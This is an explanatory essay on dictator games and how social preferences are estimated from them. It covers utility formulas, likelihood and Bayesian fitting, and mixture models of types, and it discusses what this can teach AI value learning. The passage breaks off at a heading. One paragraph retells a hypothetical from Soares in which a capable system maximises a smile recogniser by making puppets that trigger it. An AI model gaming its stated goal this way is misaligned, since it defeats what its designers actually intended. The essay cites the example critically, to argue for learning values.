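# Learning human social preferences from economic games, and what this can and cannot teach an AI system about human values

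## What does a dictator game measure, and why would an AI system learn from it?

In a dictator game, one person, the dictator, divides a sum of money between themselves and another person, the receiver, who has to accept the result. Economists and psychologists use the game to study social preferences, meaning how much and in what way people care about other people's payoffs as well as their own. From enough of a person's choices, an algorithm can estimate how much that person values a euro for a stranger relative to a euro for themselves, and how much they mind having more or less than someone else. Some AI researchers want systems to learn human values from behaviour because values are hard to write down. A system could use such an estimate when dividing things among people, but whether it should do so depends on a series of assumptions about how choices in the game relate to that decision.

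### The rules

Suppose an experimenter gives Anna 10 euros and tells her that she may pass any part of it to Ben, whom she does not know and will not meet. Anna keeps 7 euros and passes 3, and the game is over. Ben has no move to make. In game theory terms, receivers "have an empty strategy set", as Collins writes in *Social preferences*. The slightly older ultimatum game differs only in that the receiver can refuse the offer, which leaves both players with nothing.

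If Ben could refuse, Anna might offer him 3 euros only because she feared that he would turn down 1 euro and leave her with nothing. Bartoš and Levely (2023) point out in *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies* that a generous offer in the ultimatum game, where the receiver can refuse, may therefore come from self-interest. A selfish dictator has no refusal to fear and keeps all 10 euros, so researchers take Anna's 3 euros as evidence of social preferences. In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) ran both games to test whether a taste for fairness could explain ultimatum offers by itself. If it could, people should give just as much when the receiver can't refuse.

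In a dictator game, the recipient cannot refuse, retaliate or bargain. If Anna and Ben also stay anonymous and play only once, the chooser has no reputation to protect. According to *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), the choice is then evidence about how the chooser values the outcomes themselves.

The gift is still ambiguous evidence. Bartoš and Levely note that researchers usually interpret it as altruism, but that a dislike of inequality or a wish to comply with a norm might also play a part. When Anna passed 3 euros, she raised Ben's payoff from 0 to 3 and cut the gap between them from 10 euros to 4. With a fixed sum, any gift up to an even split has both effects, so a person who wants Ben to have more and a person who feels uneasy about being so far ahead can make the same choice.

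Stanley and colleagues use a variant that breaks this link, the binary dictator game, in which the dictator picks one of two pairs of payoffs. For example, Anna might get 3 euros either way and choose whether Ben gets 3 or 5. She would choose 5 if she simply wants Ben to have more, and 3 if she dislikes unequal payoffs or would envy him for getting more than her. Because a single choice can fit more than one motive, researchers need many choices with different payoffs. Stanley and colleagues drew each of the four payoffs at random from 1 to 5, which makes 625 possible games.

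### Preferences and the numbers that stand for them

*Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games* (2004), a guide for social scientists, defines social preferences as how a person ranks different divisions of material payoffs between themselves and others. Anna, for example, ranks 7 euros for herself and 3 for Ben above 10 for herself and nothing for him. The guide calls people "self-interested" only if they do not care about others' outcomes at all. Someone who would pay a euro to make Ben lose two also has social preferences, because the definition does not require kindness.

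Anna's ranking is a revealed preference, meaning one inferred from what a person chooses rather than from what they say. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938 to study consumers. A shopper who buys pears when apples cost the same reveals a preference for pears, even if they say they prefer apples.

Researchers write such rankings as a utility function, a formula that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. A simple formula could count each of Anna's own euros in full and each of Ben's as a quarter. Keeping all 10 euros then scores 10, and dividing them into 7 and 3 scores 7.75. Someone who followed this formula would keep everything, just like someone who did not care about Ben. But they would give up 1 euro if Ben got 5 more, because Ben's gain would add 1.25 to the score. A dictator who gives nothing in the ordinary game may therefore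 still care a little about the receiver, but detecting this requires a game in which a small sacrifice gives the receiver a large gain.

### Why researchers use such games

Much of the dictator game's appeal is that it uses real money. A survey respondent can claim to be generous without paying anything, whereas Anna goes home with 3 euros less. (Forsythe and colleagues tested whether payment matters by running their games both with and without it.) The experimenter also sets both players' payoffs, and so knows them exactly. When somebody helps a neighbour move house, an observer cannot know how much the helper gave up or how much the help was worth to the neighbour.

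The game is also easy to repeat. A choice between two pairs of numbers is quick to make, so one person can make dozens of them while the experimenter varies the payoffs. The game goes back to the 1980s, so there are decades of human results to compare with. Bartoš and Levely describe how researchers took a standard set of games out of university laboratories and adapted them for people around the world, including people who cannot read. Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) report in *Economic Games* that psychologists now use such games in most areas of their field, for instance to study how children come to care about others.

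In 2002 the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin published people's choices in six simple dictator games. *General Social Agents* (2025) used games from that set to tune AI agents by adjusting parameters for self-interest, efficiency and aversion to inequality.

### Learning values instead of writing them in

In value learning, an AI system infers people's values from evidence instead of having them written in by hand. A household robot, for example, might look at how a family divides its chores to work out what the family considers a fair share. The usual argument for value learning is that handwritten goals leave things out. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) discusses an earlier proposal to train a recogniser of happy faces and voices, then build a system that produces as many recognised signs of happiness as it can. A sufficiently capable system would do best by making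 huge numbers of easily made puppets that set off the recogniser, because the goal doesn't specify that the smiling thing must be a person.

Soares was writing about a hypothetical superintelligence, but a simple program can have the same gap. A program whose only goal is to maximise the total amount paid out has no information about who should get the money. Soares suggests that programmers could perhaps train a system to recognise good outcomes, just as they can train one to recognise cats in a video without being able to write down a rule for doing so. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) similarly argues for learning values from demonstrations because manual design is prone to error, and adds that values vary across times and cultures. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) build on that variation in *Culturally-attuned AI*. They propose that an AI system should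 learn the values of the community it works in by observing people, somewhat as a child does, and they use altruism as their test case.

Their method is inverse reinforcement learning, which works out from people's behaviour what reward they seem to be pursuing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward, such as 1 point for a win at chess, and the system finds by trial and error how to earn it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give Google Maps as an example of the inverse method. Researchers there used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

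Economists had already been doing something very similar to inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust compare it with the models that economists fit to people's choices over time, and find a common framework. In both fields, researchers assume that people maximise some reward, subject to shocks that make their choices look partly random, and look for the reward that best accounts for what people did. A dictator game is about the smallest problem of this kind, with one decision and no future to plan for.

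Estimating the reward behind people's behaviour is harder than copying the behaviour, but it can help predict what they would do in situations that nobody has observed. In another of Rawat and Rust's examples, Denmark has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world and has seldom changed it much, so past sales give little idea of what a lower tax would do. Economists can compute the likely effect if they first estimate what buyers want from a car. Researchers who want AI systems to learn from games similarly hope that whatever explains Anna's division of 10 euros will also apply to divisions she has never made.

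### The four steps and what they assume

Imagine a housing association that wants software to divide its repair budget between buildings, in a way that reflects how much its tenants care about one another. A proposal to learn this from dictator games has four steps:

1. Observe choices. The tenants play dictator games for money, and the software records what they choose.
2. Estimate weights. For each tenant, an algorithm finds the weights on their own payoff and on the other person's, when ahead and when behind, that best fit the record.
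3. Predict choices in new cases. From the weights the software works out how each tenant would divide something they have never divided, such as repairs to their own building and the one next door.
4. Decide for people on that basis. The software divides the actual budget.

AI researchers similarly separate learning what to aim for from acting on it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) splits the task into learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training a system to earn that reward.

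Learning the tenants' preferences by observing their choices requires assuming that they understand the game and respond to little besides the payoffs in front of them. One tenant may give a few euros because a neighbour could hear about it, and another may give the same amount because they suspect that the software is learning how to divide the budget. The record would not show this difference in motive. Experimenters have begun to study the second possibility by letting people's choices train an algorithm.

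The estimate is meaningful only if each tenant has fairly stable preferences and acts on them, apart from some choice noise, the assumed randomness that makes people choose the better option more often but not always. An algorithm that allows for nothing else will treat a habit or a systematic mistake as something the person wants. The formula also has to contain the right terms. Stanley and colleagues warn that without a separate term for altruism, concern for the other person will show up in the estimate as aversion to inequality. Another problem is identification, which is whether even unlimited data could single out one of the explanations being considered. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, in which Ng and Russell introduced the method in 2000, treats this as a key issue because a large set of rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a reward that is the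 same whatever a person does is compatible with any behaviour. More varied games reduce the ambiguity but still require assumptions.

Weights learned from a game will predict the tenant's choices elsewhere only if they describe the tenant and not just the game. Stanley and colleagues are optimistic that they do, because they see splitting an inheritance or voting on a tax as basically a judgement about one's own payoff against someone else's, and about whether the gap matters. They may be right, but an inheritance also involves a will, a family history and perhaps a sister who did all the caring, and a game with two numbers on a screen has none of these. Soares retells a machine-learning parable in which a classifier learned to pick out photographs of woods with a tank hidden in them. It did very well on photographs that its makers had held back for testing, but failed on new ones. The tank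 pictures came from a cloudy day and the others from a sunny day, so it had learned to detect brightness. Similarly, weights that fit one dictator game and predict the next could still fail to predict choices outside the game.

The fourth step, the decision, needs a different sort of assumption, because it would not follow even if the first three steps succeeded. It assumes that the association should divide a common budget in the same spirit as tenants divide their own windfall. This is a claim about what is right rather than a fact about the tenants, and they may reject it themselves. Someone who keeps all 10 euros in the game can consistently want the repairs shared out evenly. In reward modelling, a user gives feedback to convey what the system should do, whereas Anna was only dividing 10 euros. The tenants will also differ from one another, so the association needs an aggregation rule,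 a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision, and it would have to choose that rule on grounds other than the tenants' play.

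## How are choices turned into numbers for fairness and generosity?

Researchers start with a formula with a few unknown numbers, such as the weight a person puts on someone else's payoff, and look for the values that make the person's recorded choices most likely. The result depends on the formula, the games the person played and how much randomness the researchers assume in those choices.

### A formula with two weights

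A formula that always counts Ben's euros at a quarter of Anna's treats Ben the same whether he is richer or poorer than her. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, use a formula that allows for a difference:

utility = (1 − αs − βr) × own payoff + (αs + βr) × other's payoff

The letters s and r are switches. The switch s is 1 when the dictator has less than the receiver and 0 otherwise, and r is 1 when the dictator has more. Since nobody can be ahead and behind at once, the formula amounts to two simpler ones:

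- ahead: (1 − β) × own payoff + β × other's payoff
- behind: (1 − α) × own payoff + α × other's payoff

If Anna's β is 0.2, keeping 7 euros and passing 3 to Ben scores 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.2. Her own euros count four times as much as Ben's, as in the simpler formula, but only while she is ahead. Someone who is ahead will pay up to β/(1 − β) euros to give the other person one more euro, which is 25 cents for a β of 0.2 and one euro for a β of 0.5.

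A weight can also be negative. With an α of −0.2, Anna would pay up to 17 cents to make a richer Ben lose a euro. Bruhin and colleagues call someone selfish if both weights are zero, altruistic if both are positive and spiteful if both are negative. A person with a positive β and a negative α dislikes inequality in both directions. Bruhin and colleagues did not expect to find anyone with a negative β and a positive α, who would help only people richer than themselves.

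Two games in Charness and Rabin's *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* illustrate why one weight is not enough. (Payoffs here always appear as dictator first, receiver second.) In one game the dictator chose between (700, 200) and (600, 600), and in the other between (600, 300) and (500, 700). Both times the dictator could give up 100 units to give the receiver 400 more, so a formula with a single weight would predict the same choice in both games. But 73% of dictators helped when this made the payoffs equal, and only 33% did when it left them with less than the receiver. The groups were small (22 students in Berkeley and 36 in Barcelona), so some of the difference may come from who took part.

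### How the best-known formulas fit in

The most famous formula in this field looks different at first. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, start from a person's own payoff and subtract a penalty for inequality:

utility = own payoff − envy × (amount behind) − guilt × (amount ahead)

The parameters that Fehr and Schmidt write as α and β are often called "envy" and "guilt". When Anna is ahead, the formula is own payoff − guilt × (own payoff − other's payoff), which rearranges to (1 − guilt) × own payoff + guilt × other's payoff, so guilt equals the weight when ahead. When she is behind, the formula rearranges to (1 + envy) × own payoff − envy × other's payoff, so the weight when behind is −envy. An α of 0.5 in their article, which means a strong dislike of being behind, therefore corresponds to a weight of −0.5 here.

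Fehr and Schmidt also restrict the values. They assume that guilt is at least 0 and below 1, because a person with a guilt of 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead. They set no upper limit on envy, and mention that a person with an envy of 4 would give up a dollar to make the other lose 1.25. They also assume that envy is at least as large as guilt, citing an earlier study in which people minded being behind more than being ahead. These restrictions rule out anyone who would pay to help a richer person, and anyone who enjoys being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe that people who enjoy being ahead exist, but leave them out because they would hardly affect the outcomes of the games in the article.

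Charness and Rabin write the weights as ρ when the chooser is ahead and σ when the chooser is behind, and they allow σ to be positive or negative. Collins notes in *Distribution* that their formula is equivalent to Fehr and Schmidt's but makes it easier to consider preferences other than a dislike of inequality. Charness and Rabin add a third number that lowers both weights if the other person has behaved badly. This number has no effect in a dictator game because the receiver does nothing.

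| | Weight when ahead (β) | Weight when behind (α) | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruhin and colleagues | β | α | either sign |
| Fehr and Schmidt | guilt | −envy | β from 0 to below 1, α no higher than −β |
| Charness and Rabin | ρ | σ | either sign |

Whether α can be positive matters most in practice. Charness and Rabin asked dictators to choose between (400, 400) and (375, 750). The unequal division scores 375 + 375α, so it beats 400 only if α is above 1/15. About half of the 80 dictators chose it, which Fehr and Schmidt's restrictions could explain only as a mistake. Yet when helping cost the dictator nothing, in a choice between (400, 400) and (400, 750), 31% of 26 dictators chose the equal division, which fits a negative α. Anyone with an α below −1/3 would prefer (0, 0) to (200, 800), but none of the 36 dictators given that choice picked (0, 0). A formula that fixes the sign of α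 in advance would misdescribe some of these people.

### Letting giving respond to its price

In the ordinary dictator game, the two-weight formula never makes keeping 7 euros and passing 3 Anna's single best choice, though people do make such divisions. Each euro she passes to Ben while she is ahead changes her score by 2β − 1, so she should keep all 10 euros if β is below 0.5 and give until they have 5 each if it is above 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that some dictator experiments suggest there is a sizeable group of people whose dislike of being ahead does not grow in proportion to their lead.

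Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, use a curved formula instead. They varied the price of giving by having 176 students divide tokens that could be worth more to one person than to the other. With 60 tokens, students passed an average of 12.7 when a token was worth twice as much to themselves, 14.6 when it was worth the same to both, and 19.4 when it was worth twice as much to the receiver. Eckel concludes in a later review, also titled *Giving According to GARP*, that people's giving responds to prices and budgets much as their purchases do.

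Before fitting a formula to students' choices, Andreoni and Miller checked whether any sensible utility function could explain them. If a student chose division A when B was available, and in another game chose B when A would have left tokens over, no such function could account for both choices. The same is true of longer cycles of such choices. Only 18 students were inconsistent in this way, and only three of them seriously so. When people choosing at random were simulated with eight budgets, 78% were inconsistent, so the students' result was unlikely to be luck. Passing the test means that some utility function fits a student's choices, but it doesn't show which one.

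The one that Andreoni and Miller chose is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, which economists also use for ordinary purchases:

utility = (a × own payoff^c + (1 − a) × other's payoff^c)^(1/c)

The number a measures how much the person favours themselves, and c measures how readily they accept a smaller payoff for one person in exchange for a larger one for the other. With a = 1, only their own payoff counts. With a = 0.5 and c = 1, they want the largest total, so they give everything away when each euro they give up brings the other person more than one euro, and nothing when it brings less. As c becomes very negative, only the smaller payoff counts, so they equalise the two payoffs. With a = 0.7 and c close to 0, Anna's best division of 10 euros is 7 for herself and 3 for the other person.

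Depending on the value of c, people may pass more or fewer tokens when each token becomes worth more to themselves. The estimates imply that students who leaned towards equal payoffs would pass 38% of their tokens when a token was worth the same to both people, and 45% when it was worth three times as much to themselves, because the receiver would then need more tokens to match their payoff. For students who leaned towards the largest total, the share would fall from 28% to 4%, but it would rise to 78% if a token was worth three times as much to the receiver. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, later presented such games as graphs, which let them collect enough choices to study each person separately.

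The CES formula cannot represent envy, because a higher payoff for the other person never lowers the score. Andreoni and Miller tested for envy with 34 of their students. In one task, a student held 10 tokens, the other person held 130, and the student chose what every token would be worth, from 0 to 10 cents. At 10 cents, the student would earn $1 and the other person $13. At 6 cents, they would earn $0.60 and $7.80. Eight students chose less than the maximum value in at least one task of this kind, mostly when they had fewer tokens than the other person, giving up some of their own money to reduce the other person's payoff.

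The two-weight formula can express this with a negative α, but it does not fit well either. In this task the score is the token value times (10 + 120α), so it is highest at 0 cents if α is below −1/12 and at 10 cents if α is above. But only one student ever went to zero. The others stopped in between, as a curved formula that allows envy would predict. Breitmoser remarks that the CES formula captures giving in dictator games well, but that altruism in general has proved much harder to write as a utility function than its simple definition suggests.

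Psychologists often reduce social preferences to a single angle, the social value orientation. On a graph with a person's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis, the angle is the direction in which the person would like to move. Someone at 0 degrees cares only about their own payoff, someone at 45 degrees counts both payoffs equally, and someone at −45 degrees wants the biggest possible lead. A weight of 0.2 on the other's payoff corresponds to about 14 degrees. In one version of the test, people make 24 choices between neighbouring points on a circle, and the researcher adds up the arrows from the centre to each chosen point. The direction of the total arrow gives the angle, and its length indicates how consistent the choices were. The angle is easy to compare between people, but it assumes that a person gives the other's payoff the same weight whether they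 are ahead or behind. A newer version includes extra questions that test whether generous people want to increase the total payoff or reduce the gap.

### Why a fixed sum hides the motive

In a game with a fixed sum, every euro given helps the receiver and narrows the gap at the same time. Suppose that Anna divides 10 euros, and consider two possible versions of her:

- Generous Anna counts each of Ben's euros as 0.6 of her own and does not mind inequality.
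- Gap-averse Anna gives no weight to Ben's payoff as such, but loses 0.3 for each euro of difference between them in either direction.

If she gives g euros, Generous Anna's utility is (10 − g) + 0.6g, or 10 − 0.4g. Gap-averse Anna's is (10 − g) − 0.3 × (10 − 2g), or 7 − 0.4g. Up to an even split, each euro given lowers both utilities by 0.4. They would therefore make the same choices, and if their choices were partly random, they would make the same mistakes equally often. We could not tell them apart by having them play the game a thousand times, or with 20 euros instead of 10, so identification fails.

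Varying the sum helps a little to distinguish the two motives. If Anna can choose (9, 1) or (8, 4), giving up 1 euro brings Ben 3. Generous Anna's utility rises by 0.8 and Gap-averse Anna's by only 0.2. Both prefer to help, though Gap-averse Anna is closer to indifferent and would refuse more often by chance. The difference is bigger when Anna starts out behind and chooses between (4, 6) and (3, 9), because helping then widens the gap. Generous Anna's utility rises from 7.6 to 8.4 and she helps, but Gap-averse Anna's drops from 3.4 to 1.2 and she refuses. In the two-weight formula, Generous Anna has an α and a β of 0.375, whereas Gap-averse Anna has a β of 0.3 and an α of −0.3.

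Bruhin and colleagues built their experiment on this principle. Each student played 39 dictator games with two options: 13 in which the dictator was always behind, 13 in which the dictator was always ahead, and 13 in which the choice decided who was ahead. Choices in the last kind of game depend on both weights. In Charness and Rabin's choice between (600, 300) and (500, 700), for instance, the dictator should help if 3β + 2α is more than 1.

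Within each group, Bruhin and colleagues varied how much the dictator had to give up to change the receiver's payoff. If a dictator who is behind gives up one point so that the receiver gains one, α must be above 0.5, unless the choice was due to chance. A dictator who is ahead and chooses (690, 390) over (1,050, 270) gives up 360 points so that the receiver gains 120, which is worthwhile only if β is above 0.75. Each game thus has a threshold, and a person's choices across games with different thresholds can show which two their weight lies between. Bruhin and colleagues placed many of the thresholds close to zero, which helps distinguish selfish people from those who care a little about the receiver.

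You can't identify a person's motives even from perfect estimates of α and β. One person might value the other's euros at 0.4 of their own and also have an envy of 0.4. When this person is behind, the two terms cancel out and only their own payoff matters. Another person might have no altruism or envy, only a guilt of 2/7. Both have an α of 0 and a β of 2/7, so they rank all pairs of payoffs alike. Their different motives don't affect predictions of their choices between payoffs, but would matter to anyone who wanted to honour the altruism and ignore the envy.

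Stanley and colleagues use a formula with separate terms for self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt. They raise payoffs and the gaps between them to a power that they also estimate. If that power differs from 1, the terms no longer substitute for one another exactly, so researchers can in principle estimate them separately by varying the payoffs. Their warning about missing terms also applies to self-interest. If researchers fix the weight a person puts on their own payoff in advance, they could never identify someone whose weight is negative.

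### From utilities to probabilities

In the model so far, a person always takes the option with the higher utility, but real choices are less consistent. If Anna once helps at a high price and later refuses at a low one, no value of β fits both choices unless the model allows for error. Researchers therefore add a random amount, called choice noise, to the utility of each option every time a person chooses, and assume that the person takes the option with the higher total.

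With a convenient assumption about how these random amounts vary, the probability of choosing option A over option B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/τ))

Here d is the utility of A minus the utility of B, and τ is the noise scale. Economists call this the logit rule and computer scientists call it softmax. Under this rule, a person is less likely to choose the worse option when the difference in utility is larger. With a noise scale of 1, a person chooses each of two equally good options half the time, an option that is better by 1 about 73% of the time, and one that is better by 4 about 98% of the time. A larger noise scale brings the last two figures closer to 50%.

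The same rule can then be used to estimate β from the recorded choices. For any candidate value of β, the algorithm computes the probability of each choice and multiplies these probabilities to get the likelihood of that β. Multiplying them assumes that the random part of one choice is independent of the random part of the next.

### Three choices, worked through

Suppose Anna plays three games in which she is never behind, so that only β matters. Each has a selfish option and a generous one:

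1. (8, 2) or (6, 6)
2. (8, 2) or (7, 5)
3. (10, 4) or (8, 6)

In game 1, the selfish option scores 8(1 − β) + 2β, or 8 − 6β, and the generous option scores 6. The generous option scores 6β − 2 more, so it is better when β exceeds 1/3. The difference is 4β − 1 in game 2, which gives a threshold of 1/4, and 4β − 2 in game 3, which gives a threshold of 1/2.

Anna picks the generous option in games 1 and 2 and the selfish option in game 3. If her choices had no noise, β would have to lie between 1/3 and 1/2. With a noise scale of 1, other values remain possible, and the algorithm compares how well each value explains her choices. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose β can only be 0 (selfish), 0.4 (moderate concern) or 0.8 (strong concern).

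| | β = 0 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of generous choice in game 1 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Probability of generous choice in game 2 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Probability of selfish choice in game 3 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Likelihood (product) | 0.028 | 0.231 | 0.196 |
| Belief afterwards, from equal starting beliefs | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.43 |

The maximum likelihood estimate is the value with the highest product, 0.4. If β could be any number between 0 and 1, the estimate would be about 0.55, which is outside the range from 1/3 to 1/2 in which all three choices were optimal. Raising β from 0.4 to 0.55 increases the probabilities of the two generous choices from 0.60 and 0.65 to 0.79 and 0.77. This outweighs the fall in the probability of the selfish choice in game 3 from 0.60 to 0.45, although that choice now counts as a mistake. So the best estimate can imply that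 the person made a mistake even when another value would explain every choice without one.

Bayesian updating assigns a probability to every candidate value instead of picking one. The starting probabilities, called the prior, are equal here. After each choice, the algorithm multiplies each value's probability by the probability of that choice under that value, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After game 1, the probabilities of the values 0, 0.4 and 0.8 are 0.07, 0.36 and 0.57. After game 2, they are 0.03, 0.31 and 0.67, so strong concern looks more than twice as likely as moderate concern. The selfish choice in game 3 changes them to 0.06, 0.51 and 0.43, which makes moderate concern the most likely.

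Three choices are strong evidence against selfishness, but they hardly separate moderate concern (0.4) from strong concern (0.8). A fourth game, with a choice between (10, 4) and (7, 6), would help because its threshold is 0.6, halfway between those two values. If Anna picked the selfish option again, belief in 0.4 would rise to 0.68 and belief in 0.8 would fall to 0.21.

The conclusion also depends on the noise scale and the prior, which Anna did not choose. If the noise scale were 0.25 instead of 1, the same three choices would give a 99% probability that her β is 0.4, because someone with a β of 0.8 would almost never make the selfish choice in game 3. Researchers normally estimate the noise scale along with the weights, which takes many more than three choices. If the prior gave an 80% probability that Anna was selfish and divided the rest equally among the other possibilities, the probability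 that she was selfish would still be 35% after the three games.

Real studies use the same method with more numbers. Bruhin and colleagues multiply probabilities over all of a person's games. They fit one set of weights to everyone's pooled data, a separate set to each person, or one set to each of a few types of people. Stanley and colleagues update beliefs about several numbers at once, starting from a prior that describes the population. Six numbers with nine possible values each give 531,441 combinations to reweight after every choice. For their larger formulas, they therefore track only a sample of the combinations, a method called a particle filter. In their simulations, the results correlated above 0.99 with those of the full calculation.

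### A formula or a pattern-finder

An AI system could also learn to predict Anna's choices without any formula for what she wants. For example, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) trained a random forest on 30 dictator choices to predict the next one. A random forest combines many decision trees by taking their most common prediction. Each tree sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether the receiver would get less than 400 points. Training selects these questions by how well they separate the choices in the training data.

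With a pattern-finder, nobody has to guess the right terms beforehand. For example, Anna might help whenever she would still keep at least 5 euros, and refuse otherwise. A tree can represent this rule with one question. The two-weight formula has no term for it, so fitting it would give a compromise value of β and a lot of noise. Given enough choices, a pattern-finder should therefore predict choices in games like those it was trained on at least as well as a wrong formula. Thirty choices may be too few, however, whereas the formula has only three numbers to estimate, two weights and a noise scale.

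Both the forest and the formula can predict poorly when payoffs are much larger than those in the data. A forest trained only on payoffs up to 10 euros has no questions about larger amounts, so when it predicts a choice between (100, 40) and (80, 60), it will treat 100 euros much like 10. The formula can compute an answer from the larger amounts, but the answer may be odd. With a β of 0.4 and a noise scale of 1, Anna has a 40% chance of being generous in game 3 and only a 2% chance when all the payoffs are ten times larger. Her weights are the same in both cases, but the noise stays the same size while the stakes grow. Someone who believes that people choose between 100 and 80 euros much as they choose between 10 and 8 would have to make the noise grow with the stakes.

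A formula can also connect games that look different. Andreoni and Miller applied their estimates to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people separately decide whether to cooperate and each earns more by not cooperating. They predicted that between 6% and 22% of choices would be cooperative, and in an earlier experiment of theirs, 20% were. A forest trained on dictator games would not have the right inputs to make this prediction. But the predicted range is wide, and a formula can fail in a new game too. Bruhin and colleagues found that people whose estimates gave no positive weight to others still repaid a stranger's trust when it cost them only a moderate amount. Because the formula has few parts, researchers have a fairly good idea of what to look for after such a failure, such as a reason for repaying trust that has nothing to do with payoffs.

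Readability matters even more if the estimates guide decisions about people. Stanley and colleagues prefer their model to a neural network partly because each of its numbers has a psychological meaning. If the housing association's software reported an α of −0.3 for a tenant, the association could see that it was about to count a neighbour's repairs as a loss to the tenant, and could decide to leave envy out. A forest might spread the same envy over hundreds of trees. The association could still detect it by testing how the predictions change in made-up cases where the neighbour gets more, but it would have no single number to correct. A readable number can also mislead, since the α of 0 in the earlier example could result from altruism and envy cancelling out.

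The two approaches can also check each other. If a forest is much better than the formula at predicting choices that neither has seen, people are following some regularity that the formula leaves out. Researchers can look for that regularity and add a term for it, or they can compare many candidate formulas from the start, as Stanley and colleagues did with 526.

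## What have the estimates found, and how much do people differ?

In *Dictator games* (2011), Engel pooled the results of 131 papers and found that dictators gave away about 28% of the money on average. Individual dictators differed widely. About 36% kept everything, 17% gave exactly half, and 5% gave it all away. Zhang and Ortmann re-examined Engel's analysis in 2014 and found it robust with one important exception. They found that dictators are less generous in games where they can also take money from the receiver, whereas Engel had reported no significant effect of this option.

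Some of the 36% who gave nothing may not have been selfish, because someone who cares only a little about the receiver also keeps everything in this game.

### Differences between societies

Much of this evidence comes from students in rich countries. Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010) ran the game in 15 societies, from hunter-gatherers in Tanzania to people in rural Missouri, and found that average gifts ranged from about a quarter to nearly half of the sum. People gave more in societies that bought a larger share of their food.

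Engel's data seem to point the other way. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of both ultimatum and dictator games, cites him as suggesting that people offer more in the dictator game in places where markets matter less. One possible reason for the difference is that Henrich and colleagues used the same procedure everywhere, whereas a meta-analysis compares experiments that also differ in stakes and instructions. There is little evidence for comparing societies in any case. *Social preferences across different populations* mentions only three cross-country studies that compare offers in both games.

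Surveys cover far more countries. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) asked 80,000 people in 76 countries how willing they were to give to good causes, and how much they would donate from a hypothetical windfall of 1,000 euros. People's answers varied much more within countries than between them, so an AI system could infer fairly little about someone's altruism from their nationality.

### How a model sorts people into types

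Bruhin and colleagues tried to describe these differences between people with as few numbers as possible. They invited 200 students in Zurich to play for real money, and 174 came back three months later to face the same choices again. In each session, a student played the 39 dictator games and another 78 games in which the other person had first done something kind or unkind. Fourteen of these 174 students switched back and forth so often as the price of helping rose that no weights could describe their choices, which left 160 students.

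The simplest estimate fits one set of weights to all 160 students. The average student has a β of about 0.25 and an α of about 0.09, so would pay 33 cents to give a poorer person one more dollar, but only about 10 cents if the other person was richer. At some prices, up to a fifth of the students paid to make another person worse off. Someone with two positive weights would never do this, so a model with a single set of weights can explain those choices only as mistakes.

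Bruhin and colleagues therefore used a finite mixture model, which assumes that the population consists of a few types, each with its own weights and its own amount of choice noise. Nobody knows in advance which type a student belongs to, so the model averages over the possibilities. With three types, it computes

likelihood of a student's choices = share₁ × L₁ + share₂ × L₂ + share₃ × L₃

Here share₁ is the fraction of the population that belongs to type 1, and L₁ is the likelihood of the student's choices if the student has type 1's weights. The algorithm searches for the weights, noise levels and shares that make everyone's choices most likely. Researchers choose the number of types, but they don't have to decide beforehand that one of the types is selfish or altruistic.

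With these numbers, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular student belongs to each type. For type 1, this probability is share₁ × L₁ divided by the whole sum. Suppose that in ten similar games a strong altruist would make the generous choice 70% of the time and a moderate altruist 30% of the time. If Anna is generous in seven of the ten, her choices are about 30 times as likely for a strong altruist as for a moderate one. If 50% of the population are moderate altruists and 40% are strong altruists, the probability that she is a strong altruist is about 96%, ignoring other types.

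To choose the number of types, Bruhin and colleagues measured how ambiguous these assignments were, relative to how much the extra types improved the fit. Three types came out best in both sessions:

| Type | Share of students | Pays when ahead | Pays when behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | about 40% | 86 cents to give the other $1 | 19 cents to give the other $1 |
| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | 15 cents to give the other $1 | 7 cents to give the other $1 |
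| Behindness-averse | about 10% | no significant amount | 78 cents to take $1 from the other (as reported) |

The strong altruists have a β of about 0.46 and an α of about 0.16, and the moderate altruists have a β of about 0.13 and an α of about 0.07. When strong altruists were ahead, kind treatment raised the amount they would pay from 86 cents to $1.59. It had almost no effect on moderate altruists.

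The 78 cents is probably a miscalculation. Under the formula, someone with a negative α pays at most −α/(1 − α) dollars to lower a richer person's payoff by one dollar. Reaching 78 cents would take an α of about −3.5, but the games could only measure weights between −3 and 1. An α of −0.44 gives about 30 cents, or 78 cents if one forgets the minus sign. These students would still give up money to make a richer person poorer, but less than the table shows.

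Bruhin and colleagues found no purely selfish type, and they checked with simulated data that their method would have found one if it existed. In an ordinary dictator game, however, the formula predicts that even the strong altruists would give nothing, apart from noise, because their β of 0.46 is below the 0.5 needed for giving. The types describe choices between two options better than how people divide a sum freely.

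The three types were stable over the three months. When Bruhin and colleagues tried two or four types instead, the estimated weights changed considerably between sessions, and the fourth type only split the moderate altruists further. The three types also predicted students' behavior in other games almost as well as separate estimates for each student, using 12 preference parameters instead of 640.

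### Half the public dislikes inequality in both directions

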